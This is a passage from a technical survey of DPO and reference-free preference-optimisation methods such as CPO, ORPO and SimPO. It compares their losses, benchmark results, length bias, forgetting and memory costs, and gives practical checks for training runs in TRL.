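Liu and colleagues then looked at individual tokens and found that DPO generally lowered their probabilities. Most tokens changed little, but a few changed enormously, and a smaller β made these extreme changes more common. They note that a log-probability change of −10 nats makes a token about 22,000 times less probable. A constraint on the probabilities of whole responses doesn't prevent such changes, because small changes on hundreds of other tokens can mask a large fall on one.

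Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which a model generates to finish its response, lost the most log-probability. If a model stops after any given sentence with a probability of 0.2, it writes five sentences on average. Halving that probability, a change of only 0.7 nats, raises the average to ten. If the log-probability falls by 10 nats, the model will practically never stop before the length limit. Consistent with this, smaller values of β generally led to longer responses.

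### Removing the reference

The same study removed the SFT reference from the loss and trained the Mistral model again without adding anything in its place. It also tried the loss whose reference is the probability of the response without its prompt. The table gives the best result for each loss:

| Training | Score | Ranking accuracy | Mean length in tokens | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 | – |
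| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| Bare loss | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |
| DPO with a prompt-free reference | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |

The bare loss achieved about 60% of DPO's improvement over the SFT model.

DPO still scored higher, but the size of its lead is uncertain. With 804 instructions, the standard error of each score is probably a little over one point, so a gap of 3.4 points is larger than chance would usually produce but not overwhelming evidence. Each setting had only one run, and the best β for each loss was chosen using the same benchmark that measured the result. At β = 0.1, which many developers use without further tuning, DPO scored only 1.2 points higher than the bare loss.

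The clearest difference is in response length, which more than tripled under the bare loss but stayed near DPO's level with the prompt-free reference. That reference ignores the prompt but, like any language model, tends to give longer responses lower probabilities. The extra length under the bare loss therefore probably comes from having no baseline for length, rather than from losing the SFT model's knowledge of what to answer.

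The paper's example outputs fit this view. When asked for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread, the model trained with the bare loss wrote a long answer with nested lists of toppings and a chatty farewell. Liu and colleagues call the answer overly verbose, but it is fluent and ends properly.

They also compared the end-of-sequence token in chosen and rejected responses. The bare loss gave the token more extreme probabilities overall, but DPO produced a larger difference between the two kinds of response, which means that it had learned more about when a response should end. They conclude that the reference stabilises the model's behaviour. These figures are averages over several values of β, so they don't describe the two best runs directly.

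Liu and colleagues argued that a β of 100 worked best because higher entropy helps prevent degeneration. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, offer some evidence against this. When they added an entropy bonus to their preference loss, a 360-million-parameter model did worse on general benchmarks and in comparisons of its responses. Their loss differs from the bare loss, so the result is only suggestive.

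As suggested earlier, a large β may instead end training on a pair almost as soon as the policy ranks it correctly. The SFT model already ranked about 44% of held-out pairs correctly, and similar pairs in the training data would have had no influence at the start. The others would have lost their influence one by one as the policy came to rank them correctly. The factor of 100 wouldn't necessarily make the steps larger, because common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient. The loss of correctly ranked pairs would also help to explain the length, since the pairs that remain are mostly those with a longer chosen response.

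This interpretation is an inference from the formula. One test would be to measure the margins after training, which should be small and positive for most pairs if the interpretation is right. Another would be to train with a small β and a cap on the margin. If the capped run also avoided degeneration, entropy would not be needed to explain the result.

### Knowledge and mathematics after training

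AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows instructions. A model could improve on it while forgetting facts or getting worse at arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues did not test for that. Other researchers have measured these abilities after DPO, but they either trained with a reference or used a method that changes more than the reference.

Results with the reference vary. *RoadMapper* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3 32B to plan research projects, and the model's scores on general tests stayed stable or improved. Its score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, rose from 69.6% to 71.9%. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of the DPO loss, tested its models on knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics. It found no consistent decline from the SFT models and notes that the effects of preference training differ between tasks and model families.

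Najafi and Fyshe obtained worse results with small models and long runs. They trained models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters for five epochs, then measured each model's average accuracy on ten general benchmarks and its win rate against its own SFT model. A win rate of 50% means no change. With DPO at β = 0.01, the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 44.7% to 11.8% during training. The 135-million-parameter model never got above 16.3% at any β they tried.

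Training that improved responses could also reduce general ability. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the DPO checkpoint with the best win rate averaged 43.7% on the benchmarks, while the checkpoint with the best benchmark average reached 47.7%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 57.4% and 59.2%. Training the larger model updated only a small set of added weights, which may have limited the decline.

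These results show that a reference doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities, but they can't show how much worse the same runs would have been without one. Huang and colleagues trained one model with SimPO, which uses no reference, and it lost 2.4 points of factual accuracy, while the DPO model lost 0.7. They attribute the difference to the missing reference, but SimPO also divides by length and adds a target margin, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reference's effect. A proper test would be to train the same SFT model once with DPO and once with the bare loss, match the two runs by how far they moved from the SFT model, and then compare knowledge, mathematics and fluency.

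### What to monitor in a run

The training loss can look normal while the model deteriorates, with or without a reference. Several measurements that take little compute are more informative. Each needs a baseline from the SFT model because no single value is safe for every model.

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Mean log-probability of chosen and of rejected responses, separately | Both fall steadily while the margin grows |
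| Length of newly generated responses | Mean length keeps rising, or more responses reach the length limit |
| Repetition, such as the share of four-word sequences that recur within a response | A clear rise over the SFT model |
| KL divergence from the SFT model, on newly generated responses | A sudden acceleration, or growth without better responses |
| Benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code | A fall larger than the variation between repeated runs |

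A fall in the chosen responses' log-probability is worth investigating but doesn't necessarily mean training should stop, because the probability may have moved to equally good wordings. Neither log-probability in the first row shows where it went, so one has to read what the model now writes.

One can estimate the KL divergence by sampling a few hundred responses from the policy and averaging log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over them, with the SFT model as π_ref. Responses from the training data are unsuitable because they may be text the policy no longer produces. The total grows with length, so it also helps to divide it by the number of tokens. A run that uses no reference in its loss can still use this check, and then needs the SFT model in memory only during the measurement.

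If training takes several rounds, each round's policy should always be compared with the original SFT model. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO, using each round's policy as the next round's reference. Performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. Compared with the latest reference, the policy might seem to have changed only a little in each round.

Many benchmarks present a few possible answers and check which one the model assigns the highest probability, so the model never has to write anything. A model that can't end its responses may still score well on these benchmarks. In Najafi and Fyshe's experiments, the smallest DPO model had its best benchmark average at a checkpoint where its responses won only 6.2% of comparisons. At least one test should therefore require complete written answers, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems.

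Choosing β or a checkpoint by the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs is convenient, but it can lead to a damaged model. Najafi and Fyshe found that this accuracy was highest at β = 0.01 for all their models, including the Llama model that collapsed at that value. Choosing by the quality of generated responses is safer. Saving checkpoints often also helps, because it makes it possible to return to a version from before the decline.

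## What reference-free methods add in its place

The bare likelihood-ranking loss can improve a model, but it favours long responses and does not stop the chosen response from becoming less probable. The established reference-free methods change the loss to address one or both problems. CPO adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. ORPO does too, and compares the two responses by their odds. SimPO divides each log-probability by the length of the response and adds a fixed margin. When one of these methods beats DPO, the improvement may come from what the method adds, whether or not removing the reference helped.

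### CPO: fine-tuning on the chosen response

The CPO loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(βΔ_θ) − log π_θ(y_w|x)

The second term is the SFT loss on the chosen response. Xu and colleagues, who introduced CPO for translation, derive it from a constraint that keeps the policy close to π_w, the distribution the chosen responses come from. The divergence in this constraint is

KL(π_w ‖ π_θ) = E[log π_w(y|x)] − E[log π_θ(y|x)]

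where both averages run over responses from π_w. Only the second average depends on the policy, so the policy gets closer to π_w by making the chosen responses more probable. DPO's reference is a model from before preference training, whereas this term ties the policy to the chosen text itself, which another model may have written.

The likelihood term corrects a weakness that DPO shares with the bare loss. In the earlier example, if the log-probability of both responses fell by another 10 nats, the DPO loss would not change, but the CPO loss would rise by 10.

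In the formula, the likelihood term is also much stronger than the bare loss. Its gradient acts on the chosen response's log-probability with a weight of 1, while the bare loss acts on each response with a weight of at most β, usually 0.1. Training code that averages the likelihood term over tokens, as SFT code often does, weakens that term, so two runs described as CPO can differ considerably. For a translation of 40 tokens, the averaged likelihood term has a weight of 0.025, while the bare loss has a weight of 0.05 when β is 0.1 and both translations are equally probable.

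Xu and colleagues started from ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, and trained only 12 million added parameters. They used about 22,000 pairs in 10 directions, between English and each of Czech, German, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Most source sentences had three candidate translations, one each from a human translator, GPT-4 and ALMA. Two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated the candidates, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. These are the average scores after one epoch at β = 0.1:

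| Training | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA) | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

The SFT row is CPO with only the likelihood term. It helped translation into English and slightly hurt translation from English. Xu and colleagues report that the bare loss alone did worse than the two terms together, and that adding the likelihood term to DPO also improved it significantly. Much of the gap between CPO and DPO in the table may therefore come from the likelihood term, which makes the gap poor evidence for removing the reference. DPO also ran with its default β, untuned, for only about 170 training steps. Its scores stayed within 0.6 points of where they started,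 so it may have changed the model too little.

The same scoring models were used to choose the training pairs and evaluate the results, which could have inflated CPO's scores. As a check, four bilingual speakers rated translations of 400 Chinese sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 5.16 for the CPO model and 4.86 for ALMA, so the improvement over ALMA seems real, though the speakers did not rate the DPO model.

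Another experiment in the paper fits the earlier analysis of gradient weights. Xu and colleagues replaced each rejected translation with a damaged copy of the chosen one, deleting some words and swapping others. The XCOMET scores fell to 92.80 for translation from English and 88.23 for translation into English, close to those for SFT alone. A translation model already assigns damaged text very low probability. If the damage lowers the log-probability by 50 nats, the bare loss starts with a weight of 0.007 at β = 0.1, leaving almost only the likelihood term. In DPO, the pair would start with a weight of 0.5. This explanation is an inference, since the paper did not measure the weights. Damaged text may also be a less useful example of what to avoid.

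### ORPO: preference training and fine-tuning in one stage

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine SFT and preference training in one stage. They start from a base model, so there is no SFT model to use as a reference. They had noticed a problem with SFT on chosen responses alone. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model this way, the rejected responses became more probable too, because both kinds are the same sort of text. ORPO keeps the SFT loss and adds a penalty on the rejected response:

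P(y|x) = exp( log π_θ(y|x) / |y| )

odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x))

L = −log P(y_w|x) − λ · log σ( log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x) )

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the comparison. P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so response length has much less influence than in the bare loss. In the example pair, the 60-token response averages −1.5 nats per token and the 20-token response −1.2. Their values of P are 0.22 and 0.30, their odds are 0.29 and 0.43, and the log of the odds ratio is −0.41. The comparison has a weight of 0.60 if the longer response is the chosen one and 0.40 if it is the rejected one. Hong and colleagues describe the odds as how much likelier the model is to generate a response than not to generate it. That would be true if the odds were computed from the response's actual probability, which is e⁻⁹⁰ for the 60-token response, but they are computed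 from P, which is 0.22.

They prefer odds to a plain ratio of P because odds don't require pushing the rejected response's P down as far. Suppose P is 0.8 for the chosen response. For the comparison's weight to fall to 0.12, the rejected response's P must fall to 0.11 with the plain ratio but only to 0.35 with the odds ratio. In their test on UltraFeedback, the plain ratio quickly drove the log-probability of rejected responses below −4 nats per token, while the odds ratio did so only after the model had begun to overfit.

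Differentiating the log odds multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by 1/(1 − P). This factor is close to 1 when P is low and reaches 10 at P = 0.9, so it amplifies the gradient most for text the model already predicts well. The ORPO paper incorrectly says the amplification occurs when P is low.

The likelihood term prevents displacement only if it is strong enough. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with three values of λ. At 0.1, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses stayed close together and did not fall. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less probable. At 1.0, both became less probable. The λ = 1.0 model was also worse than the λ = 0.1 model at mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, but better at role-play and the humanities.

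ORPO beat DPO by a wide margin in the paper's comparisons, but the DPO baselines were weak. On AlpacaEval 2, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 model scored 6.35% with ORPO and 0.78% with SFT followed by DPO, but it had scored only 0.11% after SFT alone. With Llama 2 7B, both the DPO model and the SFT model it started from gave unusable responses. Hong and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for every DPO run and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, at least five times higher than any Meng and colleagues considered when they tuned DPO for similar models. In their study of reference policies, Liu and colleagues trained a working DPO model at the same β from Tulu 2 7B, which is also based on Llama 2.

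A better comparison is with Zephyr β, which other developers trained from Mistral 7B with SFT and DPO. It scored 10.99%, and the ORPO model trained on the standard version of UltraFeedback scored 11.33%. With standard errors of nearly one point each, the difference is too small to separate the two models, though matching a two-stage method in one stage would still be a useful result.

ORPO may reduce the variety of responses, which the KL penalty is partly meant to protect. Hong and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar they were. For Phi-2, the average similarity between responses to the same prompt was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO. Responses to different prompts were less similar with ORPO (0.52) than with DPO (0.60), so the model was not giving one stock answer to every prompt. Because the DPO baseline was weak, it is hard to attribute either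 difference to the reference model.

### SimPO: dividing by length and adding a margin

SimPO uses no likelihood term. For one pair, its loss is

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

Meng and colleagues used β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.3 and 1.6 in their main experiments. These β values are not comparable with DPO's 0.1 because β here multiplies an average instead of a sum.

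In the example pair, dividing by length removes the part of the 66-nat gap that came from length and leaves the difference in wording, 0.3 nats per token. DPO's reference removes both at the start of training. At β = 2, the remaining difference contributes −0.6 to the expression inside the sigmoid if the longer response is the chosen one, and +0.6 if it is the rejected one. The starting weights are:

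| Loss | 60-token response chosen | 20-token response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, SFT reference | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bare loss, β = 0.1 | 0.9986 | 0.0014 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Dividing by length nearly restores the balance between the two labels. It also changes the direction of the gradient for a single pair, which the choice of reference in DPO cannot do. Each token in the 20-token response has three times the influence of a token in the 60-token response, whereas in DPO every token counts equally.

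The margin γ keeps a pair influential for longer. Without it, the weight falls to 0.5 when the two averages are equal. With γ = 1 and β = 2, the chosen response must lead by γ/β = 0.5 nats per token to reach the same weight, making its tokens on average 1.65 times as probable. The loss continues to fall as the lead grows beyond that point. Some papers write γ inside the brackets that β multiplies, so a value copied from one formula into the other can be several times too large or too small.

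Meng and colleagues tested each addition by removing it. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with the judge's correction for length:

| Training | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without division by length | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |

Division by length matters most. Without it, SimPO becomes the bare loss with a margin, and the models wrote long, repetitive responses, though they still scored above their SFT models. Meng and colleagues also found that this version learned poorly from training pairs whose chosen response was the shorter one, as expected from the bare loss's starting weights. Removing the division had a less consistent effect on the length of new responses, making the base model's AlpacaEval responses 26% longer but the instruct model's 6% shorter.

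With γ = 0, SimPO scored higher than DPO in both columns, so the margin is helpful but not essential. Raising γ improved the ranking of held-out pairs throughout the range tested, while response quality first rose and then fell. A larger γ also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses, partly because a response that averages −1.5 nats per token can gain at most 1.5. A large gap therefore has to come from making the rejected response less probable, which tends to make the chosen response less probable too because the two often share much of their wording.

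Meng and colleagues present the average log-probability as the quantity that guides generation, and Çağatan and Akgün repeat the claim that SimPO's reward ranks responses as the model does when generating. This is true of procedures such as beam search when they compare complete responses by their average log-probability. The AlpacaEval experiments used ordinary sampling, which draws one token at a time and never compares whole responses. The stronger argument for dividing by length is that the loss works much worse without it.

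### Comparisons with a tuned DPO

For their main experiments, Meng and colleagues tuned DPO as well, trying β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and four learning rates. The base models had only SFT on an open dataset before preference training on UltraFeedback. The instruct models were finished chat models, and they trained on pairs of their own responses. The scores are again length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

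| Model | SFT model | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

The paper gives two different CPO scores for the Llama 3 base model, 10.8 and 12.3, and the table uses the higher one.

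Tuned DPO scored higher than CPO and ORPO for all four models, although both had beaten untuned DPO in the papers that introduced them. The tasks and starting models also differed, so tuning doesn't fully explain the reversal. But beating DPO only at β = 0.1 is weak evidence against using a reference model. ORPO was designed to skip the SFT stage and start from base models, but Meng and colleagues found that it worked better starting from SFT models, which is how they ran it here.

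CPO's responses were often long. For the Mistral instruct model, they were 48% longer than SimPO's and almost twice as long as the SFT model's. CPO also had the highest score of any method for that model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions that does not correct for length. CPO's likelihood term does not remove the length preference of the bare loss. Translations of a sentence vary little in length, which may be why CPO did so much better in translation than in chat.

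SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. Standard errors are a little over one point, so chance alone probably doesn't explain such a consistent lead. However, Meng and colleagues allowed SimPO 48 possible combinations of settings (two values of β, six of γ and four learning rates) and DPO only 12, and a wider search is more likely to find a good setting. Better data also narrowed the gap. When they ranked the Llama 3 instruct model's responses with a stronger reward model, SimPO led by 53.7 to 48.2 with the length correction, but both methods scored 47.5 without it.

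Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, found a similar split:

| Model | Method | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | DPO | 39.5 | 41.8 | 1,909 |
| | SimPO | 37.7 | 44.0 | 1,763 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | DPO | 70.4 | 66.9 | 1,900 |
| | SimPO | 66.1 | 73.1 | 1,754 |

SimPO beats DPO after correcting for length, but loses to it otherwise. The correction is sensible because the judge favours long answers. Sun used datasets that Meng and colleagues had published, so this partly repeats their experiment. The comparison is also not neutral, since Sun introduces a competing method and describes its tuning in detail, but not the tuning of the baselines.

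Sun's method keeps DPO's reference and also uses the frozen model to generate its most predictable response to each prompt. The loss penalises the policy for giving that response a high probability, but only while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The length-corrected score rose to 46.4 for Llama 3 and 78.2 for Gemma 2, above SimPO's. The best version of the penalty used the policy's average log-probability with no reference, even though the DPO part of the loss kept one.

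### Mathematics and general knowledge

Meng and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | SFT model | DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
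| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 67.4 | 64.6 |
| Mean change from SFT model | – | −8.3 | −11.0 | +0.6 | +2.5 |

SimPO lost an average of 11 points, but DPO lost more than 8 even with its reference. The methods with a likelihood term preserved mathematical ability without any reference. Imitating the chosen responses protected this ability far more than comparing with the SFT model did.

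Meng and colleagues tested this more directly by adding the likelihood term to SimPO for the Llama 3 instruct model trained on the better-ranked data. The model's GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1, recovering most of the drop from the SFT model's 68.7, but its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, fell from 53.7 to 41.4. Including the term does not always preserve math performance. RRHF, an older reference-free method that also includes it, reduced the Mistral base model's GSM8K score from 28.1 to 4.8.

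General knowledge changed much less. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, SimPO lowered scores by an average of 0.8 points across the four models, and DPO lowered them by 0.6. Both methods raised truthfulness scores, SimPO by 1.6 to 14.1 points. SimPO's average over all six general benchmarks in the paper was within 0.7 points of DPO's for every model. If the missing reference had caused widespread forgetting, the gap should have been larger.

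Meng and colleagues credit this to a low learning rate, preference data that cover many subjects, and the general robustness of language models. They also measured the policy's divergence from the SFT model on the chosen responses of held-out pairs and found it reasonably small, but this measurement could miss drift towards text that occurs in neither response. They saw no collapse in properly tuned runs, but they warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates.

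In the Pre-DPO paper, Pan and colleagues argue that SimPO is less robust without a reference model and needs stricter conditions to avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. This is compatible with SimPO's good benchmark results, because Meng and colleagues trained cautiously, for only one epoch and with learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training, but gives no measurements. A direct test would be to raise the learning rate step by step for both methods and record where forgetting begins in each.

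### How much memory and time the methods save

When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on eight H100 processors, SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per processor. These savings are much smaller than Xu and colleagues suggest when they write that DPO doubles both the memory and the processing time.

These figures are close to what one would expect. A training step runs the policy forwards to compute the loss and backwards to compute the gradient, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. If a forward pass is one unit, the policy needs three units for each pair. The reference needs only a forward pass, so removing it saves at most a quarter of the total. Common training set-ups with the Adam optimiser store about 16 bytes for each trained parameter, including the gradient and the optimiser's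 running averages, and 2 bytes for each frozen parameter. The reference therefore takes up 2 of every 18 bytes, or 11%, before counting the memory for intermediate results.

The absolute saving can still be large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the memory saved for a 70-billion-parameter model at 70 to 140 gigabytes, which may determine whether a run fits on the available hardware. But training all of that model's parameters, at 16 bytes each, would take over 1,100 gigabytes. The saving is smaller still when a run trains only a few added parameters. In the CPO experiments, for example, a reference could share the policy's 13 billion frozen weights and differ only in the 12 million added ones.

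ORPO needs half as many forward passes per batch as DPO, since it runs one model instead of two on each response. Hong and colleagues counted these passes but did not time the training. ORPO also skips the separate SFT stage, which could save more computation than removing the reference does. But they trained the smaller models for up to ten epochs with ORPO, compared with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO.

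A DPO trainer can avoid most of the memory cost by computing the reference log-probabilities in advance and storing them. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO could then use as little memory as SimPO, although standard implementations at the time didn't do this. The reference still has to process every pair once, so storing the values saves no computation in a single-epoch run. Over three epochs, it reduces the extra computation from a third of the policy's own to a ninth, and a team that tries 12 settings on the same data can use the stored values for all of them. Tuning SimPO's additional parameter, γ, can easily cancel SimPO's remaining advantage. If it takes two more runs, those runs use more computing time than the reference would have.

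### Rewriting the variants as choices of prior

The derivation of DPO works for any fixed distribution in the place of the reference model. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, call this distribution a prior, ζ, and recover a number of DPO variants by choosing it suitably. Ordinary DPO has ζ = π_ref. Park and colleagues' version, which subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward, has a prior that makes long responses less probable:

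ζ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(−α|y|/β)

For SimPO, the prior is

ζ(y|x) ∝ π_θ(y|x)^(1 − 1/|y|) · exp(g(x, y))

where g is a further function of the prompt and the response. Dividing the policy's probability by this prior and taking the logarithm leaves log π_θ(y|x)/|y| − g(x, y), plus a constant that cancels within a pair. The first part is SimPO's average log-probability, and the second has to supply the margin γ.

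Tutunov and colleagues offer this as a way to organise a confusing literature, and it is informative for Park and colleagues' penalty. But for SimPO, the prior contains the policy being trained. The policy's exponent for a 60-token response is 1 − 1/60 = 0.983, so apart from g the prior is almost the policy itself. The prior therefore changes with the policy and cannot keep it from drifting. The derivation of DPO also assumes a fixed prior when finding the best policy, so its result does not apply to a prior that changes at every step.

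A prior that depends on the response alone also cannot produce a constant margin, because γ always favours whichever response is labelled better. Suppose the data contain three responses to one prompt, with A preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. The function g must then differ by the same fixed amount within each pair. But the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two, so the amount must be zero.

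Any loss that compares a score s(x, y) for the two responses inside a sigmoid can also be rewritten as the DPO loss by setting ζ proportional to π_θ · exp(−s/β). The existence of a prior therefore proves little unless the prior stays fixed and describes sensible text.

If labellers have no preference and choose each response half the time, the DPO loss is lowest when the model matches the reference model. The bare loss is lowest when the model gives every response the same probability. SimPO's loss is lowest when all responses have the same average log-probability per token, whatever the value of γ. If this holds for every possible response, the model gives each token the same probability at every step, so it matches the reference that is uniform over tokens. Real training covers only a tiny fraction of all responses and never gets near such a model. But "reference-free" losses still have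 a baseline, which comes from a formula instead of a second network and contains no knowledge of language.

CPO and ORPO get such knowledge from their likelihood term, which trains the model on the chosen responses. This makes them depend more on the quality of those responses. With DPO, a model can learn from a mediocre chosen response as long as the rejected one is worse, while CPO and ORPO also train it to write the mediocre response. This can do harm. For example, Qwen-written reasoning helped Olmo 3 when used in DPO pairs but not in further SFT, and a likelihood term would have reintroduced SFT-style training on that reasoning.

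## Choosing and handling the reference in a training run

Training with DPO requires choosing a reference model and a way to compute its log-probabilities. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting policy, which is also the default in common software. Other options are to use a stronger model, update the reference during training, or ignore the reference on some pairs. Each has raised scores on chat benchmarks, but the evidence comes from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and each adds settings to tune.

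### Which model to copy

If the SFT model wrote the responses in the preference pairs, the policy starts as that model and a frozen copy serves as the reference. Often, though, the pairs come from other models or from people, and there may be no SFT model that writes similar text. For this case, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the chosen responses first:

π_ref = the model that maximises E[ log π(y_w|x) ]

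The fine-tuned model is both the reference and the starting policy. Rafailov and colleagues did this for their dialogue experiments, where they had no SFT model. The model that produced the preference pairs was unavailable, so they used fine-tuning to bring the reference closer to it. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, prepared their Pythia models for dialogue and summarisation in the same way.

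This step doesn't affect the pairs' starting weights, which are 0.5 whenever the policy and the reference are identical. It mainly changes what the policy writes, so that DPO then compares responses the policy might plausibly produce. Because the step trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses, it makes sense only if they are at least as good as the model's own.

A developer can also keep the model and replace the responses. Pan and colleagues had two instruction-tuned models write six responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. The difference in length between paired responses averaged 29.6% and 22.4% of the longer response in the two new datasets, compared with 46.5% in the original. Reference margins are probably smaller in such data, which would make the choice of reference less important.

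### Computing the log-probabilities

The simplest method is to keep the reference in memory as a second model. In TRL, a widely used training library, the user can pass this model to the trainer as `ref_model`. If the user leaves this argument empty, the trainer uses the policy's state before training as the reference, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation. This is still ordinary DPO, though an empty `ref_model` is easy to mistake for training without a reference.

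The second method is to run the frozen model over the dataset once and store the results. With two 4-byte numbers per pair, 64,000 pairs take only about half a megabyte. TRL has an option for this called `precompute_ref_log_probs`, and EasyDeL, another training library, has one with the same name that is off by default. TRL doesn't support the option for streamed datasets or with Liger Kernel, a set of faster GPU routines. The stored values are valid only for the exact text that the frozen model processed, so one has to compute them again after changing the prompt template, the tokenizer or the maximum length.

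The third method works when training updates only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model, as in LoRA. Switching the adapter off restores the starting model, which can then compute the reference log-probabilities without a second copy. A GitHub user recommended this for a fine-tuning notebook that loaded a separate reference unnecessarily.

The adapter method can give the wrong reference if SFT also produced an adapter, because switching off every adapter then gives the model from before SFT. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists several solutions. One is to load two instances of the model, each with the SFT adapter. Another is to merge the SFT adapter into the base weights and train a new adapter on top.

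TRL's `reference_free` setting differs from all three methods. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the relevant lines of code. When the setting is on, the code sets Δ_ref to zero for every pair, which gives the bare likelihood-ranking loss with its bias toward long responses. It doesn't divide by length or add a likelihood term, so it is neither SimPO nor CPO. TRL's current list of losses also includes `sigmoid_norm`, which the documentation credits to the SimPO paper but describes only as dividing by length. Anyone who wants SimPO itself would need to check in the code whether this loss still subtracts the reference.

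### Checking the first step

If the policy and the reference are identical, Δ_θ equals Δ_ref for every pair. Before the first update, the DPO loss must then be

−log σ(0) = ln 2 = 0.693

whatever the data and whatever β. A different value means that the two models differ, or that they received different text.

One possible cause is dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. If it is active in the policy but not in the reference, identical weights give different log-probabilities. Another is numerical precision. TRL's trainer loads the policy in 32-bit precision by default when the user gives it the model's name, but a reference that the user loads separately may use the precision in its configuration file, which is often 16-bit. If rounding shifted the log-probability of every token in a 300-token chosen response by 0.01 nats in the same direction, the response's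 log-probability would be off by 3 nats. At β = 0.1, the loss on that pair could be 0.554 instead of 0.693.

The average loss can hide such errors. If the expression inside the sigmoid is +0.2 for half the pairs and −0.2 for the others, the average is 0.698. It is safer to print the implicit rewards for each pair in one batch and confirm that they are all very close to zero. TRL also logs the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. At the first step this can be 0% in a correct run, because equal rewards don't count as a correct ranking. The logged loss is an average over the logging interval, so one should log every step at the beginning.

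IPO's squared error starts at (1/(2β))², which is 25 at β = 0.1. The bare loss's starting value depends on the pair. For the earlier pair with 60 and 20 tokens, it is 6.6 if the chosen response is the longer one and 0.001 if it is the shorter one. A run that is supposed to have no reference but starts at exactly 0.693 on every pair is probably using one.

The check cannot detect a wrong model that was loaded as both the policy and the reference. It also doesn't apply when the reference is deliberately different from the policy. In that case, one can first run a single batch with a copy of the policy as the reference, then switch to the intended reference.

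### A stronger model as the reference

In their study of reference policies, Liu and colleagues tested whether a better model makes a better reference. They trained the same two policies as in their other experiments, one based on Mistral 7B and the other Tulu 2 7B. The stronger references were Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40. These are the best scores over all values of β, with the best β in brackets:

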